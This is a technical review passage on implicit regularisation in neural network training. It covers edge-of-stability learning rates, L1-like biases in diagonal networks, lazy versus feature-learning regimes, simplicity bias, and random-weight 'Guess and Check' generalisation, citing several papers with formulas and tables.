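In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) compared where training ends at different learning rates. They trained their basic network, which has two hidden layers of 200 neurons, on 5,000 images from either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All runs in a comparison started from the same weights, used the whole training set at every step and stopped at the same training loss. They also computed the path of gradient flow and recorded s, the highest sharpness along it.

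The outcome changed abruptly at a critical learning rate of about 2/s. Below it, the final norm and sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate and were close to those of gradient flow, although the weights differed noticeably. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly as 2/η while the norm rose. The norm grew steadily during training, so its rise was not a by-product of the oscillations.

The critical rate also depends on when training stops. Gradient flow reaches sharper regions as the loss falls, which raises s and lowers the critical rate. A run that stops early can therefore use a larger learning rate and still end with the same norm as gradient flow.

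The same trade-off appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with both squared loss and cross-entropy, but there were exceptions. When Matveev and colleagues widened the basic network without deepening it, the norm on MNIST fell at first and then stayed almost constant. When they made the starting weights ten times larger, the final L2 norm was very high and fell as the learning rate increased.

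The solutions with the smallest norm did not have the lowest test error in any setting. On MNIST with squared loss, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate. CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy showed the same pattern more weakly, and CIFAR-10 with squared loss did not show it. Where test error improved towards one end of the range, it always improved towards large learning rates and large norms.

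These results count against the idea that practical networks generalise because training minimises a weight norm, but they are weaker evidence about sparsity. Matveev and colleagues measured the L1 and L2 norms of the full weight vector and the sum of the nuclear norms of the weight matrices. The L1 account concerns a norm over products of weights or over whole neurons. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, half the sum of squared weights is an upper bound on the variation norm, so the weights can grow while the variation norm stays the same. The researchers also did not count active neurons. The "smallest norm" here is the smallest among the runs, which may be well above the smallest norm that fits the data.

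### One training example, two opposing biases

To show why neither bias has to be best, Matveev and colleagues analysed a diagonal network with a single training example. Each coefficient is the square of one weight, so it cannot be negative. For a solution that fits the example, the sharpness is

4 × sum over inputs of [ coefficient × (input)² ]

A small L1 norm favours the largest input, which needs the smallest coefficient to produce the right answer, while low sharpness favours the smallest input because its formula squares the inputs.

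In their illustration, the inputs are (0.5, 3) and the answer is 1. The true coefficients are (1, 1), and the label includes noise. The formulas give these values for four of the solutions that fit:

| Solution | Coefficients | L1 norm | Sharpness | Test error above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 norm | (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 12 | 1.44 |
| Sharpness of 2/η with η = 0.2 | (0.40, 0.27) | 0.67 | 10 | 0.90 |
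| Lowest test error | (0.86, 0.19) | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.68 |
| Lowest sharpness | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

With a learning rate below about 0.17, gradient descent from small weights can reach the solution with the smallest L1 norm. With a larger learning rate, it can't reach that solution and ends at one lower in the table. The best learning rate is about 0.26, where 2/η matches the sharpness of the best solution. As the learning rate increases further, gradient descent diverges well before it can reach the flattest solution, so in this example every run at the edge of stability that converged did better than the smallest-L1 solution.

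This result depends heavily on the choice of target. Both true coefficients are 1, so the target is dense and a bias towards sparsity is bound to do badly. If the true coefficients were (0, 1), the L1 solution would have the lowest test error of all the model's solutions that fit the data, and larger steps would only increase that error. The example proves that minimising the L1 norm is not always best, as dense targets in ordinary regression also show. It does not show that large steps help when the target is sparse.

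Matveev and colleagues show that with many training examples and independent Gaussian inputs, the sharpness is roughly proportional to the largest coefficient. Reducing sharpness therefore means shrinking that coefficient by spreading the weight over many inputs, the opposite of what an L1 penalty does. The proportionality is only approximate because their upper and lower bounds on the expected sharpness differ by a constant factor.

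The two biases can also favour the same solution. In a model that predicts uvx with x = 1, the sharpness at an exact fit is u² + v², so the flattest solution also has the smallest weights. Matveev and colleagues cite a similar result for matrix factorisation, where the flattest solutions also have the smallest nuclear norm if the training data include every entry of the matrix. In such cases, flat solutions could generalise well because their norm is low.

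### Noise can shrink the effective initialisation scale

In a two-layer diagonal network, the noise from the small batches in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can act like a smaller initialisation scale α. Each coefficient is βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and one step of gradient descent multiplies pᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and qᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that coefficient. The product of the two weights therefore changes by the factor

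1 − 4η²gᵢ²

Under gradient flow, pᵢqᵢ keeps its starting value of α², which determines the penalty. With finite steps, the product shrinks whether the gradient gᵢ is positive or negative. Training then ends approximately where gradient flow would have ended from smaller starting weights, which is closer to the L1 solution. Noise that averages to zero in gᵢ still adds to gᵢ², so it makes the product shrink faster. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2021 that noise can be beneficial in these networks.

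The same factor explains why large steps can affect SGD and full-batch gradient descent differently. Even, Pesme and colleagues compared the two in 2023. Suppose there are 100 training examples, every input is randomly −1 or +1, and the correct answer is the first input. The coefficients start close to zero, so every prediction is initially wrong by about 1.

- With one example per step, every gᵢ is either −1 or +1, so gᵢ² = 1 for all inputs. With η = 0.1, ten such steps reduce α² by about a third for every input.
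- With the average over all 100 examples, g₁² is still 1. For the irrelevant inputs, the random signs mostly cancel, so gᵢ² is only about 0.01. Ten steps reduce α² by a third for the relevant input and by about 0.4% for the others.

A smaller α² increases the penalty per unit of a coefficient. Full-batch training with large steps therefore raises the penalty most on the input that matters, while SGD raises it evenly across inputs. This unevenness matters less as α approaches zero, because the relative sizes of the starting weights have no effect in the L1 limit of a two-layer network.

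The shrinkage stops once the network fits the data, because the errors and gradients then fall to zero. It continues if training adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. The title of a 2022 paper on this procedure gives the result: *Label Noise (Stochastic) Gradient Descent Implicitly Solves the LASSO for Quadratic Parametrisation*.

It is less clear whether noise has this effect in ordinary networks. When Matveev and colleagues repeated their basic experiments with SGD, the norm still tended to rise and the sharpness to fall as the learning rate increased. These results give no sign that noise reverses the trend, but they don't contradict the calculation for diagonal networks, because Matveev and colleagues measured norms of the individual weights.

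### Unequal layers

The theorems for diagonal networks often start every layer at the same size. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, derived the exact penalty for two layers that start at different sizes. Suppose that an input's weight starts at u in one layer and v in the other, and that the network contains a matching pair of weights that cancels the initial output. With squared loss and gradient flow, the penalty is the one that Woodworth and colleagues found, with α² replaced by

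(u² + v²) ÷ 2

The regime therefore depends on the sum of the squared weights, so one large layer is enough to make training lazy. In the earlier training example, with inputs (2, 1) and answer 2, if both weights start at about 0.007, their product is 0.00005 and training reaches (0.996, 0.007), almost the L1 solution. If they start at 1 and 0.00005, the product is the same, but the effective α² is 0.5 and training reaches (0.81, 0.38), close to the L2 solution. The imbalance persists because gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant.

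For a given product of the two layers' starting weights, the effective α² is smallest when those weights are equal. Azulay and colleagues proved that balanced layers help diagonal networks approach the L1 limit as the starting weights shrink.

Swapping u and v leaves the formula unchanged, so it doesn't matter which layer is larger, though it can in nonlinear networks. In the grokking experiments by Kunin and colleagues, networks generalised sooner when an imbalance sped up the earlier layers, so unequal layers can strengthen feature learning as well as weaken it.

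The L1 bias also depends on the diagonal architecture. Azulay and colleagues proved that a fully connected linear network with two layers and one output approaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm as its starting weights shrink to zero. This fits the link between small weights and the nuclear norm, because the network's coefficients form a matrix with one row. The only singular value of that matrix is the row's length, so its nuclear norm equals its L2 norm. The network's weights change a great deal during training, but the solution is not sparse.

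Proving this required a new technique because the earlier method requires a penalty whose curvature matches the speed at which training moves the coefficients in each direction, and no such penalty exists for fully connected networks. Azulay and colleagues rescaled time along the training path, which changes how fast the coefficients move but not where they end up. With the right rescaling, a matching penalty exists.

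### Starting from pretrained weights

Many networks are fine-tuned, meaning that their training on a new task starts from weights learned on another task instead of random ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* derives the implicit penalty for fine-tuning two-layer diagonal networks. The output weights are reset to a fixed value before fine-tuning, while the first layer keeps its pretrained weights.

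As a result, each input has its own effective α². In the table, the squares of each input's two original weights add up to 0.001, and the output weights restart from zero. The last column shows the value of the penalty formula for a new coefficient of 1.

| Original weights | Coefficient after pretraining | Effective α² | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal layers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Equal layers | 0 | 0.001 | 5.9 |
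| Output weights 14 times larger | 1 | 0.005 | 4.3 |
| Output weights 14 times larger | 0 | 0.00001 | 10.5 |

With equal layers, the penalty for using an old input is about 13 times smaller than for using a new one. The penalty is closer to L2 among the old inputs, so fine-tuning tends to use all of them, and closer to L1 among the new inputs. With much larger output weights before pretraining, the penalty is close to L1 for both kinds of input, but the preference for old inputs is weaker. The paper proves that no choice of starting weights in this model gives both a fully L1-like penalty and the strongest possible preference for old inputs.

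Whether larger original output weights improve predictions depends on the new task. In simulations, pretraining used a tenth of the inputs. Larger weights made predictions worse when fine-tuning needed all of those inputs, but better when it needed only a tenth of them, because the network then benefited from discarding most of what it had learned.

The effect of unequal layers in this model comes from a cancellation that has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary network, which limits how far the result carries over. Each coefficient is a difference of two products, and fine-tuning begins from the sum of their first-layer weights. In the table's third row, those weights are 0.76 and −0.66 after pretraining, so they mostly cancel and leave 0.10. With equal layers, they are about 1 and 0, so their sum is about 1.

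Experiments with ResNet-18 nevertheless gave broadly similar results. The researchers pretrained it on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Smaller original weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the settings did not always rank consistently. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning also compressed the features into fewer dimensions, most of them shared with the pretrained network. However, the experiments did not control how sparse the tasks were, and using fewer dimensions is closer to having low rank than to having a small L1 norm.

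### Estimating the implicit penalty directly

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose a way to estimate the penalty from a trained network instead of deriving it. If the network's final weights minimise the training loss plus some penalty, the gradients of the two must cancel at those weights. The gradient of the loss is easy to compute. The researchers choose a family of penalties, such as a multiple of the L1 norm plus a multiple of the squared L2 norm, and find the multiples for which the penalty's gradient comes closest to cancelling that of the loss.

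Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks trained with known, explicit L1 and L2 penalties, and its estimates were accurate when the penalties were moderate. Very weak penalties left too little signal, and strong ones drove most weights close to zero, where their smoothed version of the L1 norm resembles an L2 penalty.

The method also confirmed two known implicit effects, neither of which is an L1 penalty. Stopping linear regression early results in an L2-type penalty, and finite steps make gradient descent behave approximately as if the loss included η/4 times its own squared gradient.

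The hardest test concerned dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST with different dropout rates and fitted an L2 penalty to each. The penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. They then retrained ten networks from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither, so the penalty did not reproduce dropout's benefit.

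These experiments do not show whether ordinary training has an L1-like implicit bias, because Rudoler and colleagues fitted an L1 term only to networks they had trained with an explicit L1 penalty. The poor fit for dropout shows that a simple L2 penalty is inadequate there, but this is not evidence for an L1 penalty.

Adding an L1 term to the fit would not settle the question for networks that interpolate, because the gradient of the loss is zero at an exact fit, leaving nothing for a penalty to cancel. Comparing the training updates with the gradient would not help either. Gradient flow follows the gradient exactly, so there is no discrepancy to detect, and its L1 bias in diagonal networks comes from the starting weights and the way the weights multiply. A suitable test would check whether the gradient of a candidate penalty is a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's predictions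 on the training examples, which is the condition that identifies the L1 solution in diagonal networks.

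## When do sparse features make predictions worse?

Sparse features make predictions worse when the correct answer varies smoothly along directions that a few neurons cannot represent. Petrini and colleagues argue that this is why wide, fully connected networks classify images better in the lazy regime than in the feature-learning regime. Simulations support the argument for simple targets, but the evidence for images is indirect, and convolutional networks often classify images better in the feature-learning regime. Relying on few features can also cause errors when the data change after training.

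### Fully connected networks do better lazy

Petrini and colleagues compared the lazy and feature-learning regimes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They used the exact NTK of an infinitely wide network for the lazy regime. For feature learning, they trained networks 1,000 neurons wide from different initial weights and averaged their predictions, which closely approximates infinite width on these data. The lazy regime had lower test error on all three data sets.

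Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) had already found this ordering in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, using 10,000 training images sorted into two classes. Their fully connected networks did better with lazy training than with feature learning on the same three data sets and on handwritten letters. But when they reduced the MNIST images to their ten main directions of variation, feature learning did about as well or slightly better.

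Random variation between networks is a possible rival explanation. A network of finite width keeps some randomness from its initial weights, and this adds to its test error. Kernel methods have no such randomness. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that kernels outperformed fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and that averaging several networks closed the gap. But Petrini and colleagues had already averaged over initial weights. Geiger and colleagues also averaged 20 networks in each regime, and the lazy average was still better. Random variation therefore does not explain why feature learning does worse than lazy training at the same width, though it may explain why finite networks do worse than infinite ones.

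### Why a few neurons give an uneven function

Petrini and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU neuron's output has a kink where the neuron switches on. These kinks remain visible when a few such neurons are added together, but a sum of very many neurons pointing in all directions can be smooth.

The simplest smooth target is a constant. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle and the network should give the same output everywhere. With ReLU neurons spread evenly around the circle and equal output weights, the output varies as follows:

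| Number of neurons | Highest output compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% higher |
| 8 | 8% higher |
| 16 | 2% higher |

A network's output is constant only if its neurons are spread continuously. An L1 penalty over neurons works against such a spread, because it allows a solution with no more active neurons than training examples.

The lazy solution is also a sum with one term per training example, but each term is a kernel function that averages over neurons pointing in every direction, which removes most of the kinks. On an ordinary sphere, a ReLU neuron has a kink along a whole great circle, while an NTK function centred on a training example is sharp only at that example and the opposite point. On a circle, both kinds of function have just two sharp points, so the lazy solution doesn't have this advantage.

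### Error exponents for random functions on a sphere

Petrini and colleagues measured the effect using random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. These functions have no preferred direction, and a number ν sets their smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives they have. The labels contain no noise, so the harm differs from that of fitting noisy labels with a small L1 norm. The learner is a network with one hidden layer and no biases, in either the NTK limit or the mean-field limit. In the mean-field limit, the network fits the data with the smallest variation norm.

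The test error has two parts:

1. The typical distance between n training examples is n^(−1/(d−1)). Both methods reproduce the patterns in the target that are coarser than this and miss the finer ones. The missed patterns contribute an error of order n^(−2ν/(d−1)).
2. The fitted function adds fine detail of its own because of its kinks. For a smooth enough target, this contributes an error of order n^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) with feature learning and n^(−2d/(d−1)) with the NTK.

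The part that shrinks more slowly dominates when n is large. The error therefore falls like n^(−b), where

b = min(2d, 2ν) ÷ (d − 1) for the NTK

b = min(d + 2, 2ν) ÷ (d − 1) for feature learning

With d = 10, the exponents are:

| Target smoothness ν | b for the NTK | b for feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.33 |

For ν = 10, the error falls like n^(−2.22) with the NTK and n^(−1.33) with feature learning, so ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 167 with the NTK and 22 with feature learning. For rough targets, with ν up to 6, the exponents agree because both methods miss the same fine patterns, and the detail they add is no larger than what they miss. The errors can still differ by a constant factor.

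As the number of inputs d grows, the difference persists only for increasingly smooth targets, because ν must exceed (d + 2)/2. If d is the number of pixels, which is 784 for an MNIST image, ν would have to exceed 393, so the formulas can't explain the results on images. For images, the argument has to rest on particular directions in which the target varies smoothly.

### How much of the argument is proved?

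The exponents are heuristic. Petrini and colleagues proved how the fitted function behaves between its kinks when the inputs lie on a circle, and calculated the error for a slightly simplified case. In higher dimensions, they assumed that the same split between coarse and fine patterns holds. A separate calculation gives the same exponents for the kernels, but it uses methods from statistical physics that are also not rigorous.

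Simulations agreed with the theory. For a constant target with five inputs, the predicted exponents are 2.5 for the NTK and 1.75 for feature learning, and the measured errors fell at about these rates. The formulas also matched simulations with random targets of varying smoothness in five dimensions. The largest discrepancy was for feature learning on the circle with many examples, and it shrank with longer training.

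The analysis also partly assumes the sparsity it needs, because it takes the solution with the smallest variation norm to be unique and to have at most n neurons. Standard arguments support this for typical data, but they apply only to that solution, which gradient descent may not find.

Petrini and colleagues therefore trained networks in two ways. With a very weak L1 penalty, gradient descent approached the smallest-norm solution, although very slowly for large n. With no penalty but a very small output multiplier, which strengthens feature learning, gradient descent found a sparse solution that did not have the smallest norm. The number of distinct neurons still grew in proportion to n, and the test error still fell at the predicted rate. The harm thus depends on having few distinct neurons and can occur without exact L1 minimisation.

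The researchers counted all neurons that were active on the same training examples as one neuron. On a circle, n examples allow at most 2n such groups, so linear growth there partly results from the counting method. With more input dimensions, many more groups are possible, so linear growth is better evidence of sparsity.

The theory is also specific to ReLU neurons. For smooth activation functions, Petrini and colleagues still expect feature learning to hurt performance on these targets, but by increasing the error at a given n rather than by worsening the exponent.

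### Small deformations of images

In images, the researchers looked for directions in which the correct class stays the same but a sparse network's output might not. They chose small smooth deformations, which stretch and shift parts of a picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber. To measure a network's response, they calculated

R = (average squared change in output after a deformation) ÷ (average squared change after random noise of equal size)

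The deformations moved each pixel by one pixel on average. A low R means the network is smoother along deformations than along random directions. On all three image data sets, R was consistently lower for the lazy networks, which also had lower test error.

Feature learning also helped the networks ignore some useless inputs, as the L1 account would predict. On Fashion-MNIST, the feature-learning networks responded less to noise in the pixels at the image border, which are irrelevant to the class. But they still had the higher test error, so Petrini and colleagues conclude that the loss of smoothness mattered more than this benefit.

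This evidence is a correlation between regime, smoothness and error. A plot for CIFAR-10 shows neuron directions becoming sparse in the feature-learning regime, but that network was trained on only 32 images. A stronger test would vary how sparse the neurons are while keeping the strength of feature learning fixed, then measure both R and test error.

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks of width 100 to imitate one with three neurons. It used ordinary gradient descent and two other forms of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps depending on the current weights. All three methods learned features, but the final weights ranged from sparse to dense. The weights of VGG-16, an image network, showed the same patterns on CIFAR-10. Feature learning therefore does not have to produce sparse features, so even if sparsity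 makes predictions worse, feature learning in general may not.

### Convolutional networks reverse the ordering

Geiger and colleagues found that feature learning beat lazy training on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network with four hidden layers, even after averaging over initial weights. The result on Fashion-MNIST was unclear, and error was lowest in a narrow range between the two regimes. Chizat and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they made convolutional networks lazier, though much of that drop came from underfitting.

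Convolution alone does not guarantee the reversal. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without pooling, which averages features over positions in the image. With plain training at a small learning rate, the kernel beat the networks without pooling but lost to those with pooling. Weight decay and early stopping together improved the networks without pooling enough to beat their kernels. Fully connected networks did not beat their kernels with the same changes.

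Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, propose a reason for the difference. They study Bayesian networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where width and number of examples grow in proportion. In a fully connected network, learning multiplies the whole infinite-width kernel by a single number:

K(x, x′) → q × K(x, x′)

Changing the assumed size of the output weights has the same effect, so an infinitely wide network with a well-chosen setting does at least as well as any finite one. In a convolutional network, the kernel is a sum over pairs of image patches, and learning gives each pair its own weight:

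K(x, x′) → sum over patches i and j of [ qᵢⱼ × Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) ]

Here Kᵢⱼ compares patch i of one image with patch j of the other. If an image has four patches, learning can adjust a table of 16 weights instead of one number. For example, it can give more weight to the similarity between two central patches and less to the background. The mechanism requires the network to use the same filters at every position, so networks with local connections but separate weights at each position do not have it.

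This cannot be true of all fully connected networks, because some learn staircase and multi-index functions from far fewer examples than kernels need. Aiudi and colleagues say their result does not cover the mean-field scaling, ordinary optimisers or data sets about as large as the number of parameters. Petrini and colleagues use the mean-field scaling, so the two explanations apply to different networks and cannot be combined directly.

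Recent work supports the claim about fully connected networks on images. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reviews studies in which rescaling the kernel, either once or layer by layer, was enough to match the test error of such networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the comparison to deep networks. When width and number of examples are comparable, a fully connected network differs from its infinite-width limit mostly in how much its predictions vary, while a convolutional network can also differ in its average prediction. However, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that infinitely wide, fully connected networks often beat finite ones, but gives a counterexample.

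None of this explains why sparse features would stop being harmful in convolutional networks. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often lack pooling and are not stable under deformations before training, so their smoothness along deformations does not seem to come from convolution and pooling alone. They become more stable as they learn features, whereas fully connected networks become less stable. The smoothness argument can describe this difference but does not predict it.

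### Early feature learning trades bias for variance

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, found a different drawback of feature learning that does not involve sparsity. They separate the test error into bias, which is the error of the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance, which is how much the predictions change from one training set to another.

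They take a very wide linear network with the mean-field scaling and train it for one gradient step. They then use ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty, to fit a new output to the features of one hidden layer. The gradient step adds a single term to the kernel, aligned with the labels. This term grows with depth and with the square of the learning rate, and is 385 times as strong in layer 10 as in layer 1.

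The new prediction turns out to be the old one multiplied by a constant:

prediction after the step = c × prediction before the step

Without a ridge penalty, c is 1 and the gradient step changes nothing, but with a penalty c is greater than 1. A mild penalty shrinks predictions, which raises bias and lowers variance. The gradient step partly reverses this shrinkage, so bias is lower and variance higher than with the penalty alone.

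Whether this trade-off improves predictions depends on the inputs. Ridge regression shrinks the prediction least along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Multiplying the whole prediction by c can then restore it along these strong directions while leaving it smaller than before along the weak ones, which carry mostly noise. This helps if a strong direction is also relevant to the answer.

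In the analysis, the inputs have variance 1 + γ in one special direction and variance 1 in all others. Let ρ measure how well the special direction aligns with the target, from 0 to 1 in size, and let σ² be the noise variance. With half as many examples as inputs, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the ratio ρ²/σ² is 1.44. The benefit depends on whether this ratio exceeds a threshold:

| Extra variance γ | Threshold for ρ²/σ² | Effect of the step with a weak penalty |
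|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.31 | Lowers test error |
| 1 | 4.5 | Raises test error |

For γ = 10, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the best combination of a gradient step and a penalty beats any penalty alone. But if γ = 0 or ρ = 0, they prove that no gradient step can improve on a well-tuned ridge penalty.

That negative result is specific to linear networks. Damian and colleagues showed that one gradient step helps a nonlinear network find relevant directions even when the inputs vary equally in every direction. The trade-off also disappears in a network that interpolates without a penalty, so it cannot explain the results of Petrini and colleagues, who let the penalty go to zero. In both analyses, the harm occurs when the data have no direction that feature learning can exploit, so it brings no advantage.

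### Relying on one feature when several would work

A network with sparse features may predict well on data like its training set and still fail when the data change. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with images made of two halves. Each image in one class joined a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten one to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class.

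After training, the researchers randomly swapped either the photographs or the digits between images. The networks still separated the classes perfectly after the photograph swap, but their performance fell to chance after the digit swap. They had relied entirely on the digits, although each photograph still showed a car or a truck.

Such a bias can also reduce accuracy without any change in the data. In one synthetic data set, the simplest input could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the other 49 inputs could predict all of them through a more complicated rule. The networks still relied on the simplest input. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) solved the problem.

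Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it, which is not a measure of sparsity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) connect simplicity to the L1 account in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They start from Chizat and Bach's result that an infinitely wide network in the feature-learning regime reaches the largest margin for the variation norm. In their data, the inputs are independent within each class, and only one input separates the classes with a single threshold. They prove that if training converges, and under some technical conditions, every neuron becomes one of two kinds, both of which depend only on that input. No other use of the same total weight would give a larger margin, so the L1-like bias makes the network ignore every other useful input.

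They also found similar behaviour in the lazy regime on a more specialised data set, so a bias towards few features does not always come from feature learning. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that two-layer networks with small initial weights have a simplicity bias, without assuming that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

Later work suggests that this bias is partly avoidable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar collages of digits and photographs, and changed which part of the image the networks relied on by changing only the activation function. With enough training, however, the networks again relied mainly on simple features. Morwani and colleagues removed the directions that one network used, trained a second network on what remained, and found that combining the two made predictions more robust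 to noise.

The best amount of simplicity bias also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, needed different amounts of the bias to classify images from a new source than to resist deliberate alterations. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the amount of training data matters as well. In this theory, a network adopts a more complex feature only when the improvement in its predictions outweighs the extra information needed to describe that feature. More data can therefore move the network from a simple but misleading shortcut to a more reliable feature. If the complex feature is the unreliable one, a smaller training set can prevent the network from learning it.

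## Can overparameterised networks generalise without a sparse bias?

Overparameterised networks can generalise to some extent without gradient descent, and so without any L1-like bias it might add. In small experiments, networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data also classified most new examples correctly, although well-initialised gradient descent did much better. Other proposed explanations are a preference for simple functions that exists before training, or a reweighting of input directions. Several of these explanations also include a preference for few neurons or few directions, so not all of them are alternatives to sparsity.

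### Drawing random weights until a network fits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with a procedure they called Guess and Check, which redraws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. At similar values of a normalised loss, these networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture. On this view, called the volume hypothesis, weight settings that fit the training data and predict well fill far more of the parameter space than those that fit it but predict badly.

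The procedure is practical only for tiny training sets. A classifier that guessed each binary label by coin toss would need 65,536 attempts on average to match 16 labels, and about 4.3 billion to match 32.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks with perfect training accuracy for each method.

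| Method | Range of random weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check | −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Standard, smaller range | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had drawn weights between −1 and 1 for both methods. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. Gradient descent then practically stops, while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. The range makes no difference to Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases rescales the outputs but doesn't change the predicted classes.

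This result partly supports both sides. The architecture contributes a lot, because the test error is 17.2% without gradient descent, compared with about 50% for random guessing. But gradient descent with standard initial weights reduces the error to 3.7%. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found, test accuracy improved in almost every case, although these networks already fitted all the training images.

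The experiment does not show that the improvement comes from an L1-like bias. Smaller initial weights helped, as the L1 account would suggest, but the vanishing gradients are a simpler explanation. Peleg and Hein measured how far the class boundary was from the images, not how many neurons the networks used.

### Width and depth have different effects

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks were more accurate after gradient descent. With Guess and Check, width barely changed either the accuracy or the probability that random weights fitted the data, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made the random networks less accurate, and the trained ones either less accurate or no better, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.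 Peleg and Hein stress that this result concerns very small training sets and that depth often helps when data are plentiful.

Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helped random networks. They compared networks at equal loss, after dividing each output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein object that this product is not very informative about the function when networks differ in width. Dividing instead by the function's steepest slope reversed the trend, so they based their main conclusions on test accuracy alone.

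The benefit of width is also hard to explain with a simple L1 account. By Bach's argument, once a one-hidden-layer network has as many neurons as training examples, widening it further cannot lower the smallest variation norm with which it can fit the data. If the accuracy of trained networks keeps rising beyond that width, the likely reason is that gradient descent finds good solutions more easily in wide networks. Consistent with this, the narrowest networks predicted well after training on 400 examples, so they could represent much better solutions than gradient descent found from a few examples.

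### Unused neurons make small networks common

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use a counting argument to explain why random networks that fit the data can generalise. Suppose a small network, the teacher, produces the labels. A larger network can compute the same function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the others have output weights of zero. These unused neurons can have any input weights, so an enormous number of weight settings compute the teacher's function, whereas a function that needs every neuron has no unused weights to vary.

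Let p be the probability that a random network computes the teacher's function. Guess and Check then stops after about 1/p draws at most. In effect, it chooses from a list of 1/p functions drawn up before it sees the data, and the number of examples needed to choose reliably from a list grows with the logarithm of its length. For a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

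n = [ ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ] ÷ ε

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. For d inputs, one hidden layer without biases, h* neurons in the teacher and h in the larger network,

ln(1/p) ≤ (d × h* + h) × ln Q

The first term covers the input weights of the copied neurons, and the second covers all the output weights. With 100 inputs, three teacher neurons, 1,000 neurons in the larger network and four possible values per weight, about 18,000 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% probability. Counting every parameter of the larger network would raise the requirement to 1.4 million examples.

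The guarantee weakens as the network grows, because each unused neuron must have an output weight of zero. With 10,000 neurons, it requires about 143,000 examples. Buzaglo and colleagues compare this with a rule that explicitly chooses, among the networks that fit the data, the one with the fewest non-zero weights. The bound for that rule does not depend on the size of the larger network, so explicitly preferring sparsity gives the better guarantee when the network is very wide.

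It is unclear whether real tasks have small enough teachers. The bound can account for ResNet-50's 25% test error on ImageNet only if a network with 5% as many channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters, can produce the correct labels. Buzaglo and colleagues note that standard training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher usually have probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore count weight settings that stay close enough to a copy to compute nearly the same function. They prove that the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most of order

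w × d × W × D ÷ n

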